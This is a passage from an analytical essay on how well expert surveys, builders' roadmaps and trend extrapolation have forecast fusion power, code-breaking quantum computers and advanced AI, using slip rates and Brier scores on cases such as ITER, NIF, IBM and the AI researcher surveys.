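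Part of the rise is automatic because the ten-year window ends in 2032 for a 2022 survey but in 2035 for a 2025 survey, so an expert whose views never changed would still report a higher chance each year. The 2024 answers give an idea of the size of this effect. Between the ten-year and fifteen-year questions, the lower average rose from 19 to 39 per cent and the upper from 34 to 62, or about four to six percentage points for each extra year. From 2024 to 2025, the ten-year averages rose by 9 and 15 points. Roughly two-fifths of that rise would have happened even if nobody had changed their views.

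A slip rate removes the effect, but it needs a date, such as the year in which the lower average reaches 50 per cent, found by drawing a straight line between the neighbouring answers. On this measure, the 2022 survey implies that the machine will arrive in about 2040, the 2023 and 2024 surveys imply nearly 2042, and the 2025 survey implies about 2040 again. (Counting the last survey from 2026, when it came out, would add a year to its date.) The slip rate was therefore about 1.3 in the first year, close to zero in the second and about −1.8 in the third, or about −0.2 over the three years together. The upper averages give dates between 2035 and 2037, which also hardly moved. So the headline figure nearly doubled at the upper end while the date it implies stayed about the same. These forecasts have been far more consistent than the published fusion forecasts, though this doesn't yet show whether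 they are accurate.

The calculation also shows that the dip of 2022–2023 was in the fifteen- and twenty-year estimates. The ten-year chance did not fall in 2023. The lower average for fifteen years rose only from 31 to 33 per cent, less than the passing of a year would produce, and the lower average for twenty years fell from 59 to 56 per cent. Panel turnover explains some of this, because the 18 people who had answered every survey shifted less than the whole group.

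Others really had become more pessimistic. One respondent to the Global Risk Institute's 2023 survey expected a leading type of superconducting qubit to hit a limit on scaling "very soon". Frank Wilhelm-Mauch of Saarland University wrote that the field was slightly behind schedule, because error correction had not yet produced a logical qubit that outperforms the physical qubits inside it. Funding mattered too, as only 44 per cent of respondents that year expected it to grow, the first time the figure had dropped below half. Mosca and Piani had already suspected that the 2021 answers, given during an investment boom, were "extra optimistic". According to Ivezic, they attribute the dip in their latest report to tighter venture capital and a general recalibration after the pandemic.

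The link with funding is hard to interpret. A funding cut can delay a machine, so an expert who moves the date in response is being reasonable. But an expert may just be reacting to the mood at conferences, and the survey results don't show which is happening.

Some respondents keep their forecasts a fixed number of years away, as in the joke about fusion. One explained in 2023 that they had intentionally given roughly the same probabilities every year since 2019, so that "the projected timeline is gradually pushed forward", which is a slip rate of 1. Another wrote in 2022 that in 20 years' time either the machine would exist or researchers would know what stood in the way. An almost identical comment in the 2024 survey gives "approximately 20–25 years' time". If the same person wrote both, the date moved from 2042 to somewhere between 2044 and 2049 in two years.

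### Who was left on the panel

The panel was larger before 2022 and has shrunk every year since. A Global Risk Institute summary mentions 47 respondents, and *Quantum Cryptographic Threat Timeline* (Graps, 2022) puts the 2021 panel at nearly fifty.

Ivezic worries that with only 26 respondents and such wide answer ranges, two or three people could change the results dramatically by switching from one answer to the next. But a respondent who moves from "below 30 per cent" to "about 50 per cent" adds only about 1 point to the lower average and 1.5 to the upper, so it would take about ten such moves to lift the upper average by 15 points.

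Departures are a more serious problem. Between 2022 and 2025 the panel shrank by 14 members, and the number of respondents who gave a probability below 5 per cent fell by 13. The number who gave even odds or better rose by only four. It is impossible to tell from these totals how many sceptics changed their minds and how many stopped answering. In an extreme case, if the six most sceptical respondents of 2024 had dropped out and the other 26 had kept their views, the ten-year range would still have risen from 19–34 to 23–42 per cent. Adding the four to six points for the passing of a year gives about 27–47 per cent, very close to the 28–49 per cent that the survey found.

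This probably did not happen. Experts who declined in earlier years cited lack of time or their employers' policies. There were also good technical reasons to expect a code-breaking machine sooner, since researchers had demonstrated better error correction and sharply reduced the number of qubits the attack needs. But only a comparison of the same people can exclude the possibility. Mosca and Piani made one in 2024 for the 14 experts who had answered every survey since 2019, and found their estimates for a given calendar year more consistent than those of the full panel.

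The survey's organisers have a commercial interest in the answer. EvolutionQ sells products and services that protect against quantum attacks, which the reports declare, and the reports regularly conclude that many organisations may already face an "intolerable level of risk". The interest cannot easily affect the answers themselves, given that the question is fixed and the raw counts have been available for checking. It could affect whom the organisers invite and which number they put first, and their 2024 summary leads with the upper average. Many respondents have a stake as well. Mosca and Piani noted that a growing share of the academics on the panel had joined or founded companies. All of these interests favour early dates. (Ivezic, the survey's critic, runs a consultancy in the same business and promotes his own measure of progress as an alternative.)

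Almost none of the forecasts can be scored yet. The first five-year window ran from 2019 to 2024, and no one built a code-breaking quantum computer in that time. The window from the 2022 survey closes in 2027, and 27 of the 40 respondents put the chance of such a machine by then below 1 per cent. If no one builds one, those 27 will have nearly perfect Brier scores on that question.

The specialists' forecasts look better than those of the people who buy their advice. Inside Quantum Technology's *73% of Cybersecurity Professionals Expect Quantum Computing to Crack Today's Encryption* (2019) reported that almost three-quarters of 305 senior security professionals surveyed expected quantum computers to break current encryption within five years. That period ended in December 2024 without this happening. In another 2019 industry survey, which Digitalisation World covered in *Quantum Computing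 Threat is Real and Quickly Approaching*, the median respondent thought the threat would make new encryption necessary by 2022. However, RAND's *Future Quantum Computers May Pose Threat to Today's Most-Secure Communications* (2020) concluded that the United States very likely had enough time to avert a disaster if it began preparing at once. Security professionals' knowledge of encryption did not help them predict when physicists would build a quantum computer able to break it.

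### Three surveys of AI researchers

In 1972, Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists when computers would reach adult human intelligence, and the median answer was about fifty years. That pointed to 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, though ChatGPT was well short of the level Michie asked about. Nobody repeated the survey, so we can't calculate a slip rate.

In 2016, 2022 and 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences, receiving 352, 738 and 2,778 responses respectively. They published the first survey as *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2018) and the third as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). In all three, they asked about high-level machine intelligence, assuming that scientific work continues without major disruption. They also asked about the "full automation of labour",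 the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people.

| Survey | High-level machine intelligence, 50% chance by | Slip rate | Full automation of labour, 50% chance by | Slip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | – | 2138 | – |
| 2022 | 2060 | −0.2 | 2164 | 4.3 |
| 2023 | 2047 | −13 | 2116 | −48 |

The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence held steady for six years, as one would hope from people who understand what they are forecasting. It then moved 13 years earlier in a single year. The obvious explanation is the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the second and third surveys. Over the whole seven years, the slip rate was −2. Published fusion forecasts have never shown a similar rate over a comparable period, and the quantum survey comes close only in its last year.

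Answers to narrower questions in the same surveys make the revision less impressive. The surveys also asked about 32 milestones, such as writing a bestselling novel or assembling a Lego set from its instructions. Between 2022 and 2023, the expected dates for these milestones moved one year earlier on average, and eleven of them moved later. Yet the expected date for the final goal moved 13 years earlier. Perhaps the new chatbots convinced respondents that the remaining steps would need no new ideas. It is also possible that a forecast forty years out rests on so little evidence that one striking product can shift it by a decade.

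### What the wording does

Occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to do every occupation. Full automation should therefore come no later than high-level machine intelligence. But the researchers put full automation 77 years later in the 2016 survey, 104 years later in 2022 and 69 years later in 2023. The organisers assigned the two questions to respondents at random, so a difference between the groups cannot explain the gap.

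One possible cause is that, before the question about full automation, respondents had to think about particular jobs and name one that machines would take over late. This may have brought to mind obstacles that the phrase "every task" does not. Respondents may also have pictured employers and regulators delaying automation, even though the question was about what machines could do. Whatever the cause, people can use the same survey to argue that AI researchers expect a revolution soon, by quoting 2047, or that they don't, by quoting 2116.

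A smaller effect comes from the form of the question. Some respondents gave the year by which the chance would reach 50 per cent, and others gave the chance within a fixed number of years. The second form produced later dates, so Grace and colleagues combined the two. The quantum survey has only used fixed numbers of years. Nobody seems to have tested whether quantum specialists react as AI researchers do, but if they do, they would have given earlier dates for a code-breaking machine had Mosca and Piani asked them for a year.

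### Scoring the milestones of 2016

The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence is still decades away, but most of the 2016 forecasts for narrower milestones are now old enough to check. Patrick Levermore made a first attempt in 2023, in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*. By his count, the researchers had expected nine of the 32 milestones to have happened by then, and ten had. Their Brier score was 0.21, a little better than the 0.25 for answering 50 per cent to everything. Either lengthening or shortening all the predicted waits by a factor of 1.5 made the score worse, so as of early 2023 the researchers had been neither too hopeful nor too cautious overall.

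In Levermore's table, 28 of the 32 median waits were ten years or less, so the expected dates for those milestones have now passed. A few varied examples show how much the outcomes differed. Their expected dates are rounded from the survey's published results, except the date for the Putnam competition, which uses Levermore's median of 35 years.

| Milestone | Expected by about | Outcome by December 2026 |
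|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2020 | Met: a program beat leading professionals in 2019 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 2022 | Missed: robots fold clothes, but apparently not at that speed |
| Write clear Python code for simple algorithms | 2024 | Met by 2022 |
| Write a history essay that earns a high grade at school | 2026 | Met by 2023 |
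| Match the best entrants in the Putnam competition | 2051 | Met in 2025 |

The Putnam is a very hard mathematics competition for North American undergraduates. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model DeepSeekMath-V2 had scored 118 out of 120 on the previous year's problems, on which the best human score was 90. The researchers' median forecast for the Putnam was about 26 years too late, but their forecast for folding laundry was too early. In 2024 the company Physical Intelligence showed a robot that could empty a dryer and fold the laundry, but it worked slowly, and the date by which the researchers expected robots to match a shop assistant had already passed.

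Despite the good overall score of 2023, the researchers were not right about every kind of task. Their forecasts were a few years too late for text and code, decades too late for competition mathematics, and too early for at least one household chore. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel in a count of milestones met. Whether AI forecasts should be discounted for optimism therefore depends on whether they involve physical tasks.

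The Putnam forecast also shows how quickly a score can change. We can't tell from the survey's median what chance the researchers gave to success by 2026, but suppose it was 10 per cent. In 2023 that forecast would have scored an almost perfect 0.01, since no machine had come close. It would now score (0.1 − 1)², or 0.81. Most of the fusion and quantum forecasts that look accurate today are where the Putnam forecast was in 2023. They may continue to look accurate, but good scores so far for predicting that nothing will happen are no evidence that they will.

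The Brier score cannot distinguish good forecasts from bad ones for milestones with a median date of exactly 2026, because a 50 per cent forecast scores 0.25 whether or not the event happens. Those forecasts have to be judged as a group, by comparing the share that came true with one half. A single disputed verdict, such as whether a robot assembles Lego well enough, can then affect the result.

### A panel that keeps its members

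In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys computer scientists, people in the AI industry, economists, policy specialists and superforecasters, who were selected for their accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments. Panel members are meant to answer repeatedly over several years, so the panel should have less of the respondent turnover that makes the quantum survey harder to interpret.

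In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the institute reported the panel's forecasts from April and May of when AI would outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens before 2100, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

These dates are surprisingly late next to the 2023 survey. High-level machine intelligence ought to be harder to reach, because it includes physical work and requires machines to be cheaper than people, yet the machine-learning researchers surveyed in 2023 gave it even odds by 2047. The contrast is even sharper because these dates assume the milestone arrives this century, which sets aside doubts about whether it will arrive at all. The panel includes economists and policy specialists, who may see more obstacles in workplaces. But two questions in one survey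 got answers 69 years apart, so a difference in wording could easily explain the whole discrepancy.

The panel has also answered questions with nearer deadlines, including one about the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions in mathematics for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. The experts gave about a 20 per cent chance that AI would solve one, or help substantially, by 2030. In November 2026, AI produced a proof of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. The forecast's Brier score is therefore (0.2 − 1)², or 0.64.

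One such result would not count for much, because events with a 20 per cent chance should happen one time in five. But the event came four years before the deadline, and it was the second time that a survey of experts had badly underestimated AI in mathematics. The two surveys were nine years apart and had largely different respondents. The second group underestimated AI's progress even though, by 2025, they could already see language models winning mathematics competitions.

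### Fusion companies on their own prospects

Fusion has no counterpart to these panels. Its best-known repeated survey comes from the Fusion Industry Association, a trade body that has questioned private fusion companies every year since 2021. It asks them when the first fusion plant will deliver electricity to a grid. Most give a date in the 2030s, and many say 2035 or earlier.

The respondents are the firms themselves, and nearly all of them depend on investors who have seen a schedule. A company that has raised money for a plant in 2035 can hardly tell its trade association that it expects to finish in 2050. Companies that run out of money also drop out of the survey, along with their missed dates. The survey includes no outside observers, like the neighbours in the earlier example of the late kitchens.

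The answers are still useful as a record of what the industry is promising, and in ten years they will be easy to check. But they cannot be compared with the quantum survey, where at least half of the panel once gave the machine a chance of under 5 per cent. No one seems to have asked independent plasma physicists the same question about grid electricity every year and had them answer with probabilities. The nearest substitute for fusion is still Takeda and colleagues' collection of published remarks, some of which are jokes.

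## Government plans and company deadlines

The people who build a machine know more about it than outside experts, but they also have more reason to announce an early date. Their plans are still more useful than most published predictions, because many set out a budget and a series of steps. If the builders miss the date, readers can often see which part of the plan went wrong.

### A fusion plan with five funding levels

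In July 1976 the Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA), which then ran the US fusion programme, published *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan*, a plan for a demonstration reactor. Its planners did not know how much money they would get, so the plan covered five funding levels, called "Logics".

| Funding level | Demonstration reactor | Cost from 1978 until it starts (1978 dollars) |
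|---|---|---|
| I: research at a steady level | "might never be built" | – |
| II: moderate growth | about 2005 | $16.2 billion |
| III: aggressive | 1998 | $15.5 billion |
| IV: accelerated | early to mid-1990s | $14.8 billion |
| V: maximum effective effort | about 1990 | $20.1 billion |

Logic II is slower than Logic IV but costs more, because the programme would have to pay its running costs for more years. The planners worked out Logic III in detail. Under it, the Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor (TFTR) at Princeton would start in 1981, followed by a larger test reactor in about 1985, an experimental reactor producing net electricity in about 1991, and the demonstration reactor in 1998.

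*Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program* (Rowberg, 2000) lists what Congress provided each year. In 1978 dollars, Congress gave the programme $325 million in 1978, slightly more than Logic II required ($303 million) but less than Logic III required ($410 million). It gave $322 million in 1982, when Logic III required $755 million, and $173 million in 1990, when Logic III required $746 million. Over the budget years 1978 to 1998, Congress provided about $4.5 billion, or 29 per cent of the cost of Logic III.

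Congress endorsed the goal in a 1980 law that set a target of 2000 for a demonstration reactor, but it never appropriated the money to meet that target. Stephen Dean, who had chaired the group that wrote the 1976 plan, recalls in *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program* (2004) that the United States built no major new magnetic machine after TFTR.

### Was fusion late, or only unfunded?

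Many physicists conclude that fusion was never late, because it was never adequately funded. Paz-Soldan says it was funded at a "sub-critical level". The physicist Steven Cowley, quoted in Slashdot's *Can Nuclear Fusion Put the Brakes on Climate Change?*, puts American spending at about the level of Logic I, which fusion researchers now call "fusion never". Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2022), written by a plasma physicist, says spending was below that level.

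The stronger claim is wrong for the early years. According to Slashdot, the "fusion never" level is about a billion dollars a year in recent money, or roughly $240 million in 1978 dollars. Congress provided more than that every year from 1978 to 1985 and less every year from 1986 to 1998. Funding averaged about $216 million a year over the whole period, so Cowley's use of "about" is fair.

ERDA's planners also said in advance that their 1998 date depended on a certain level of funding. Congress did not provide it, so the 1998 date can't count as a failed prediction in the way that Homi Bhabha's twenty-year forecast can.

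There are still several reasons to doubt the forecast, even though it was never tested. Congress did pay for TFTR, the first large machine in the plan, and it produced its first plasma in 1982, about a year late, a respectable result for a machine of that size. Its designers meant it to reach scientific breakeven, but its best energy gain was about 0.27. Rowberg notes that officials repeatedly postponed the demonstration of scientific feasibility during the TFTR years.

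The planners also seem to have badly underestimated the cost. They budgeted $1.2 billion in 1978 dollars to build the demonstration reactor. By 2016 the estimate for ITER, which will not generate electricity, had reached €20 billion, or about $6 billion in 1978 dollars. Building ITER as an international project with seven partners adds to its cost, but it seems unlikely that a power plant would have cost only a fifth as much.

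Earlier dates had slipped while budgets were growing. *Will We Ever Get Fusion Power?* (2024), a history from the Institute for Progress, describes the plan that the Princeton physicist Lyman Spitzer drew up in the early 1950s. He expected to know within four years whether controlled fusion was possible and, if it was, to have a prototype power reactor running within a decade. American fusion funding rose from $1.1 million in 1953 to nearly $30 million in 1958, but the plasma escaped from his machines far faster than theory predicted. In 1967 the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the programme before ERDA, aimed to show within about ten years that fusion was feasible. By 1971 its target for doing so was 1980, and in 1974 it moved the target for the demonstration reactor from the mid-1990s to the late 1990s.

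Other countries also funded fusion research, and ERDA put the American share of the world's effort at about one-third. According to IFP, worldwide spending reached nearly $1.3 billion a year by the early 1980s, slightly more than Logic III required in 1982 after adjusting for inflation. The comparison is rough because the money was split among national programmes that built similar machines, and high spending would have had to continue for another fifteen years. Still, Europe and Japan kept larger programmes going after the American cuts, and neither has built a fusion power plant.

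Lack of money explains why nobody built the later machines in the plan, but it doesn't show that they would have worked on schedule. Dean thinks that a cancelled American tokamak of the early 1990s would probably have achieved ignition, a self-sustaining reaction, by 2004. That is plausible, but a demonstration plant in 1998 would have required four successive machines to succeed at the first attempt, and the first one had already missed its main target.

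In 1990 a government advisory committee proposed 2025 for the demonstration plant, again on condition that budgets rose. The official date had slipped 25 years in the ten years since the 1980 law, a slip rate of 2.5. The American Institute of Physics reported that a presidential panel in 1995 found the 2025 date reasonable if the money was available. Congress cut the budget by a third the next year, and the department dropped the target date. A forecast that depends on funding can't be proved wrong if the funding never comes, so these forecasts are poor evidence that fusion researchers can forecast.

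### ITER and the National Ignition Facility

Two machines did get most of the money they needed, and both were late.

When seven partners agreed to build ITER in 2006, they expected first plasma in 2016. In 2010 the project moved first plasma to 2019 and planned to begin deuterium-tritium operation in 2027. In 2016 it moved the two dates to 2025 and 2035. The slip rate for deuterium-tritium operation was therefore 1.3 between 2010 and 2016, compared with 0.5 between 2016 and 2024. Wolf Street's *Biggest Nuclear Boondoggle Ever* (2016), citing the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, reports that the cost estimate also rose, from €9 billion to €15 billion in 2010 and €20 billion in 2016.

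ITER's official dates stayed fixed for years and then moved all at once. In 2022 a well-informed reviewer for Astral Codex Ten wrote that the project had largely kept to its schedule since a reorganisation in 2014, took this as a sign that its dates were reliable, and gave it a 50 per cent chance of an energy gain above 5 by 2035. Later that year the project disclosed defects in major components that would take years to repair, and its 2024 plan scheduled deuterium-tritium operation for 2039.

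Assembly has since gone well. World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026) reported that workers had installed the sixth of the nine main modules almost six months early. But they were working to a schedule that managers had just lengthened, and the physics experiments are still eight years away.

NIF is a cleaner test of the funding defence because the American nuclear weapons programme paid for it, and Dean thinks laser fusion was much better funded than magnetic fusion. In 2004 he put ignition at around 2010. Livermore later organised a campaign to achieve it by the end of September 2012. The laser reached its design energy of 1.8 megajoules that summer, but the capsules imploded unevenly, and shell material mixed into the fuel and cooled it. Computer models had predicted success. The laboratory kept changing the capsules, the laser pulses and the metal cylinder around the target, and passed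 a gain of 1 in December 2022, ten years after the campaign's deadline.

This result supports both sides of the funding argument. The programme with steady funding reached its goal, while the magnetic programme, which lacked it, did not. But the steadily funded programme also took a decade longer than its builders had said it would, because of problems with the physics.

### Private fusion companies

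Lockheed Martin, the American arms manufacturer, said in 2014 that it could build a prototype of a truck-sized fusion reactor in five years. It has never announced a working one. The Astral Codex Ten reviewer pointed out that the company had not even published evidence of a fully ionised plasma, and thought the design could not work because it had solid parts inside the plasma.

Commonwealth Fusion Systems chose a conventional tokamak with stronger magnets so it could use decades of published results. In 2022 it planned to finish building SPARC in 2025, but the machine was still not running in late August 2026. A delay of one or two years over four years gives a slip rate of 0.25 to 0.5, which is good for a fusion project, but this covers only construction. Nobody will know whether SPARC can reach a gain above 1 until it runs, and forecasts on that question were wrong for TFTR and NIF.

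Helion has the most aggressive date. In 2021 it said that its seventh machine, Polaris, would demonstrate net electricity in 2024. No one had done so by September 2026, according to nuclear-news' *Nuclear fusion’s moment of truth* (2026). In 2023 Helion signed a contract to supply Microsoft by 2028, and TechSpot's *Fusion startups keep promising power plants, the physics still says otherwise* (2026) still gave that date. But on 8 September, Neuhauser's *Helion's shifts goalpost on fusion energy* (2026) reported that the company, then valued at $15.5 billion, was "quietly hedging on its timeline". A week later, Stiffler's *Helion funding round grows to $500M* (2026) reported that it had raised more money despite the uncertainty. Helion is already building the plant for Microsoft in Washington state, though it has not yet shown that the process yields net power.

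### Quantum roadmaps

The first official American timetable for quantum computing came in 2002 from a panel working for ARDA, an agency that funded research for the intelligence services. The panel's goal for 2007 was to encode one logical qubit in several physical ones and correct its errors repeatedly. Its goal for 2012 was a system of about 50 physical qubits, too complex for ordinary computers to simulate, that could carry out the full range of error-corrected operations on several logical qubits.

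Google met the size target in 2019, seven years late, with a 53-qubit processor. Researchers could correct one type of error by 2011, but a team at Honeywell did not repeatedly correct both types on a logical qubit until 2021, 14 years late. Demonstrations with several logical qubits in 2023 and 2024 still fell short of the full range of operations. The panel was much closer on the number of qubits than on how well they would work.

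The National Academies' *Quantum Computing* (2019) was more cautious. Its committee asked the directors of large engineering projects how long such projects take, and all said at least about 8 to 10 years from a finished design. In mid-2018 nobody had published a design for a large error-corrected quantum computer. Error rates in the larger devices had to fall by a factor of 10 to 100, and the number of physical qubits had to grow at least 100,000-fold. The committee concluded that it would be "highly unexpected" for a machine able to break RSA-2048 to be built within a decade, and so far none has been.

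ITER, one of the projects the committee consulted, shows why 8 to 10 years is a minimum. If its present schedule holds, ITER will start research 28 years after the 2006 agreement. At the other extreme, the committee noted that the Manhattan Project took six years with 130,000 staff. In 2025, IBM published the architecture of an error-corrected machine called Starling and promised to deliver it in 2029. Starling would be far too small to break RSA-2048, which may justify a shorter schedule, but four years is still half the low end of the committee's range.

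Company roadmaps mix promises about qubit counts with promises about performance, and the two have very different records.

In 2020 IBM promised chips with 127 qubits in 2021, 433 in 2022 and 1,121 in 2023, and it delivered all three on time. It then planned to link chips into a system of more than 4,000 qubits by 2025. *Quantum Computing Roadmaps* (Swayne, 2025) still listed that system in May 2025, but IBM never delivered it. After the 1,121-qubit chip, the company turned to smaller processors with lower error rates, since more qubits are of little use if each adds noise. In 2024 it kept its promise to run circuits with 5,000 operations. Its error-corrected machine is not due until 2029.

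Google has promised a useful error-corrected computer by 2029 and set six milestones on the way. According to Swayne, it had reached the second, a prototype logical qubit whose error rate falls as physical qubits are added. The third is a logical qubit that fails only about once in a million steps. Almost all of Google's promises are about performance, so there have been few dates to check.

**IonQ.** In 2020 the company promised "broad quantum advantage" by 2025. It tracked its progress in "algorithmic qubits", its own measure, based on how large a set of test programs a machine can run successfully. In September 2025 IonQ announced that it had reached its target of 64, slightly early. In 2020 it had expected to use error correction by that stage, but a machine with about 100 physical qubits had few to spare for it. IonQ still missed its goal of broad quantum advantage, because paying customers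 had no broad class of problems that its machine solved better than ordinary computers.

**PsiQuantum**, which builds qubits from particles of light, skipped small machines. Around 2021 it was aiming for a commercially useful computer with a million physical qubits by about 2025, but it missed that date. In 2024 it agreed with the Australian and Queensland governments to have a large machine in Brisbane by the end of 2027. It has offered few intermediate milestones, so outsiders can hardly tell whether it is on schedule.

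Swayne lists other targets that are due now or soon, such as a 10,000-qubit machine from the French company Pasqal in 2026. He also argues that the goal seems feasible because so many independent roadmaps point to about 2029. But the companies compete for the same investors and read each other's announcements, so their dates are not independent.

### Promises about AI

Japan's Fifth Generation project was the most ambitious AI plan of the 1980s. The Ministry of International Trade and Industry launched it in 1982 with a ten-year timetable and eventually spent about $400 million on it. Its researchers aimed to build parallel computers that could perform logical inference very quickly, and expected these to lead to machines that understood speech and translated between languages with 90 per cent accuracy.

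By 1992 the project's engineers had built the parallel computers, which ran at roughly the lower end of the target speed range. The machines could not hold a conversation or translate at a useful level. Those abilities became widely available in the 2010s, more than twenty years late, through neural networks trained on data rather than through logical rules. The project was funded and its engineers did most of what they had promised, but the theory connecting the hardware to the goal was wrong. Much the same happened at NIF in 2012, when the implosions failed even though the laser worked.

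Self-driving cars are a more recent case. In 2012 Google co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to use them within five years. In 2019 Elon Musk predicted that Tesla would have a million robotaxis on the road in 2020, but none were open to the public by the end of that year. Google's project, by then called Waymo, opened a fully driverless service to the public in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020. If that service counts as fulfilling Brin's prediction, it came three years late.

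Waymo's service would not fulfill Brin's promise if he meant a car that can go anywhere. In November 2026 Waymo was providing more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). That same month, California barred its cars from freeways after several drove into a construction closure, and Waymo paused freeway rides nationwide. Driverless cars are now an ordinary service in some cities, though they still can't handle everything a human driver can. The promises failed mainly because rare situations took years to deal with, and a mistake in traffic can kill someone.

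OpenAI set much shorter deadlines for automating AI research. In October 2025 it said it aimed to have an "automated research intern" by September 2026 and a full automated AI researcher by March 2028. In *Research acceleration*, published in September 2026, it said it had met the first goal. It later estimated that in October its agents completed 46 per cent of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. The rate was 79 per cent for monitoring training runs but 25 per cent for writing code that serves models to users.

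These figures show rapid change, and many human interns would fail at such tasks too. But OpenAI had not published a test for "intern" in advance, and it judged the result itself. A critic could require success on 80 per cent of tasks and call the goal missed. The same dispute will arise over the March 2028 goal unless OpenAI says beforehand what an automated researcher must be able to do.

### The promises side by side

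| Promise | Due | Outcome by December 2026 | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERDA (1976): demonstration fusion reactor, with aggressive funding | 1998 | Funding never came | Not tested |
| Livermore: ignition at NIF | 2012 | Met in 2022 | 10 years |
| ITER (2006): first plasma | 2016 | Replaced by a fuller start in 2034 | 18 years on the current plan |
| Lockheed Martin (2014): prototype reactor | 2019 | None announced | 7 years so far |
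| Helion (2021): net electricity | 2024 | Not met by September 2026 | About 2 years so far |
| Commonwealth Fusion Systems: SPARC built | 2025 | Not yet running in late August 2026 | About 1 year or more |
| ARDA panel (2002): repeated error correction | 2007 | Met in 2021 | 14 years |
| IBM (2020): 1,121-qubit chip | 2023 | Met | None |
| IBM: system of over 4,000 qubits | 2025 | Dropped for better, smaller chips | Abandoned |
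| IonQ (2020): broad quantum advantage | 2025 | Own measure met, broad advantage not | About 1 year so far |
| PsiQuantum: useful million-qubit machine | About 2025 | Not met | About 1 year so far |
| Fifth Generation (1982): practical translation | 1992 | Met by other methods in the 2010s | Over 20 years |
| Brin (2012): driverless cars for the public | 2017 | Met in part of one city in 2020 | 3 years |
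| OpenAI (2025): automated research intern | September 2026 | Met, according to OpenAI | None |

The table can't give a base rate for missed deadlines, because people remember spectacular failures and companies publicise their successes, which makes the sample biased. But it does show that AI builders have sometimes been very late and sometimes on time, so discounting all fusion deadlines but no AI deadlines would fit these cases badly.

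### Why builders' dates come too early

Some of the bias comes from fundraising, and it can arise even when everyone is honest. Suppose that five teams want money for the same kind of reactor, which will really take ten years. Each makes an honest estimate, too high as often as too low, with a typical error of three years. If investors choose the team with the earliest date, they will choose the one whose error was most optimistic, and its estimate will average about six and a half years. Real companies also know that early dates attract money, which makes the bias worse, and investors can reward such dates for years before anyone can check them.

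Something similar happens in government. ERDA's planners had to persuade Congress that more money would bring fusion sooner, and they calculated that a faster programme could even cost less overall. They may have been right, but this was also the result that most helped their case for funding.

People also make overly optimistic plans when they have nothing to sell. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named this the planning fallacy in 1979. People forecast a project by imagining how its steps will go, and neglect how long similar projects took. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), Buehler, Griffin and Ross asked students when they would finish their theses. On average, the students predicted 34 days, or 49 if everything went as badly as it could, but they took 56. Large engineering projects overrun for many of the same reasons.

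The error grows when a plan depends on a chain of steps. If each of the four machines in ERDA's plan had an 80 per cent chance of finishing on time and working, the chance that all four did would be 0.8⁴, or 41 per cent. The planners knew that steps could fail, and described a delay of six years if they had to postpone a decision on the second machine. But they put forward 1998 as the forecast, even though they described it as the earliest possible date in their main plan.

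Redefining goals hides part of the delay. ITER replaced its first plasma milestone with a more ambitious start to research, and IBM shifted its target from the number of qubits to their quality. Both changes made technical sense, but a reader who looks only at the latest roadmap will see a project that is on schedule. The fair comparison is with the original promise, even when the new goal is better.

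### When to believe the builder

Builders' dates have been most reliable for short steps similar to ones they had already completed. IBM had made several generations of chips when it promised the next three. ITER's crews had installed five modules before they put in the sixth ahead of schedule. In such cases the builder knows its suppliers, the faults and how fast its staff work, so an outsider's base rate for large projects adds little.

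The dates were much less accurate when success depended on something nobody had observed. Livermore's staff knew more about NIF than anyone else, but they could not know how a capsule would behave at full power until they fired the laser at one. Spitzer had the same problem with his plasma, and the Fifth Generation's researchers had it with logical reasoning. In these cases, insiders knew the machine but had not yet seen the phenomenon, and outsiders were right to add years to their dates.

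Unlike fusion companies, AI companies can train a model, test it within weeks and keep the results private, so they may know of progress that outsiders will see only months later. OpenAI set its intern goal eleven months ahead, when it could already measure how well its models did parts of the job. This is a good reason to take such a date more seriously than a ten-year plan for a reactor that nobody has run.

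It is a weaker reason to trust the goal for March 2028. OpenAI set the goal 29 months ahead, for a system that would have to choose its own research questions as well as finish assigned tasks. The company has since measured rapid progress on assigned tasks. Its staff will have to build the system to find out whether that progress carries over to choosing good questions.

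## Extrapolation of measured progress

A forecaster who distrusts both experts and builders can plot a measured quantity against time and extend the line. This leaves less room for wishful thinking. But the forecaster still has to choose what to measure, which years to fit, and what level counts as reaching the milestone, and each of these choices has caused large errors.

### Fusion's triple product

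Fusion physicists have plotted the triple product for decades. Wurzel and Hsu collected published values from dozens of machines, and the table shows six of the tokamak records. The values are in particles per cubic metre times thousands of electronvolts times seconds.

| Year | Tokamak | Triple product | Doubling time since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1969 | T-3 | 2.0 × 10¹⁶ | – |
| 1974 | TFR | 1.3 × 10¹⁸ | 0.8 years |
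| 1978 | Alcator A | 2.4 × 10¹⁹ | 1 year |
| 1984 | Alcator C | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 2.6 years |
| 1991 | JET | 6.1 × 10²⁰ | 3 years |
| 1995 | TFTR | 7.9 × 10²⁰ | 9 years |

Over the 26 years, the record rose nearly 40,000-fold, doubling every 1.7 years. The number of transistors on a chip, the standard example of rapid progress, doubled about every two years. ITER's projected triple product is 7.4 × 10²¹, a little over nine times TFTR's. Had the average rate continued after 1995, a machine would have reached that level in about 2000. Wurzel and Hsu list ITER's projected result for 2039, and no tokamak has yet beaten TFTR's record.

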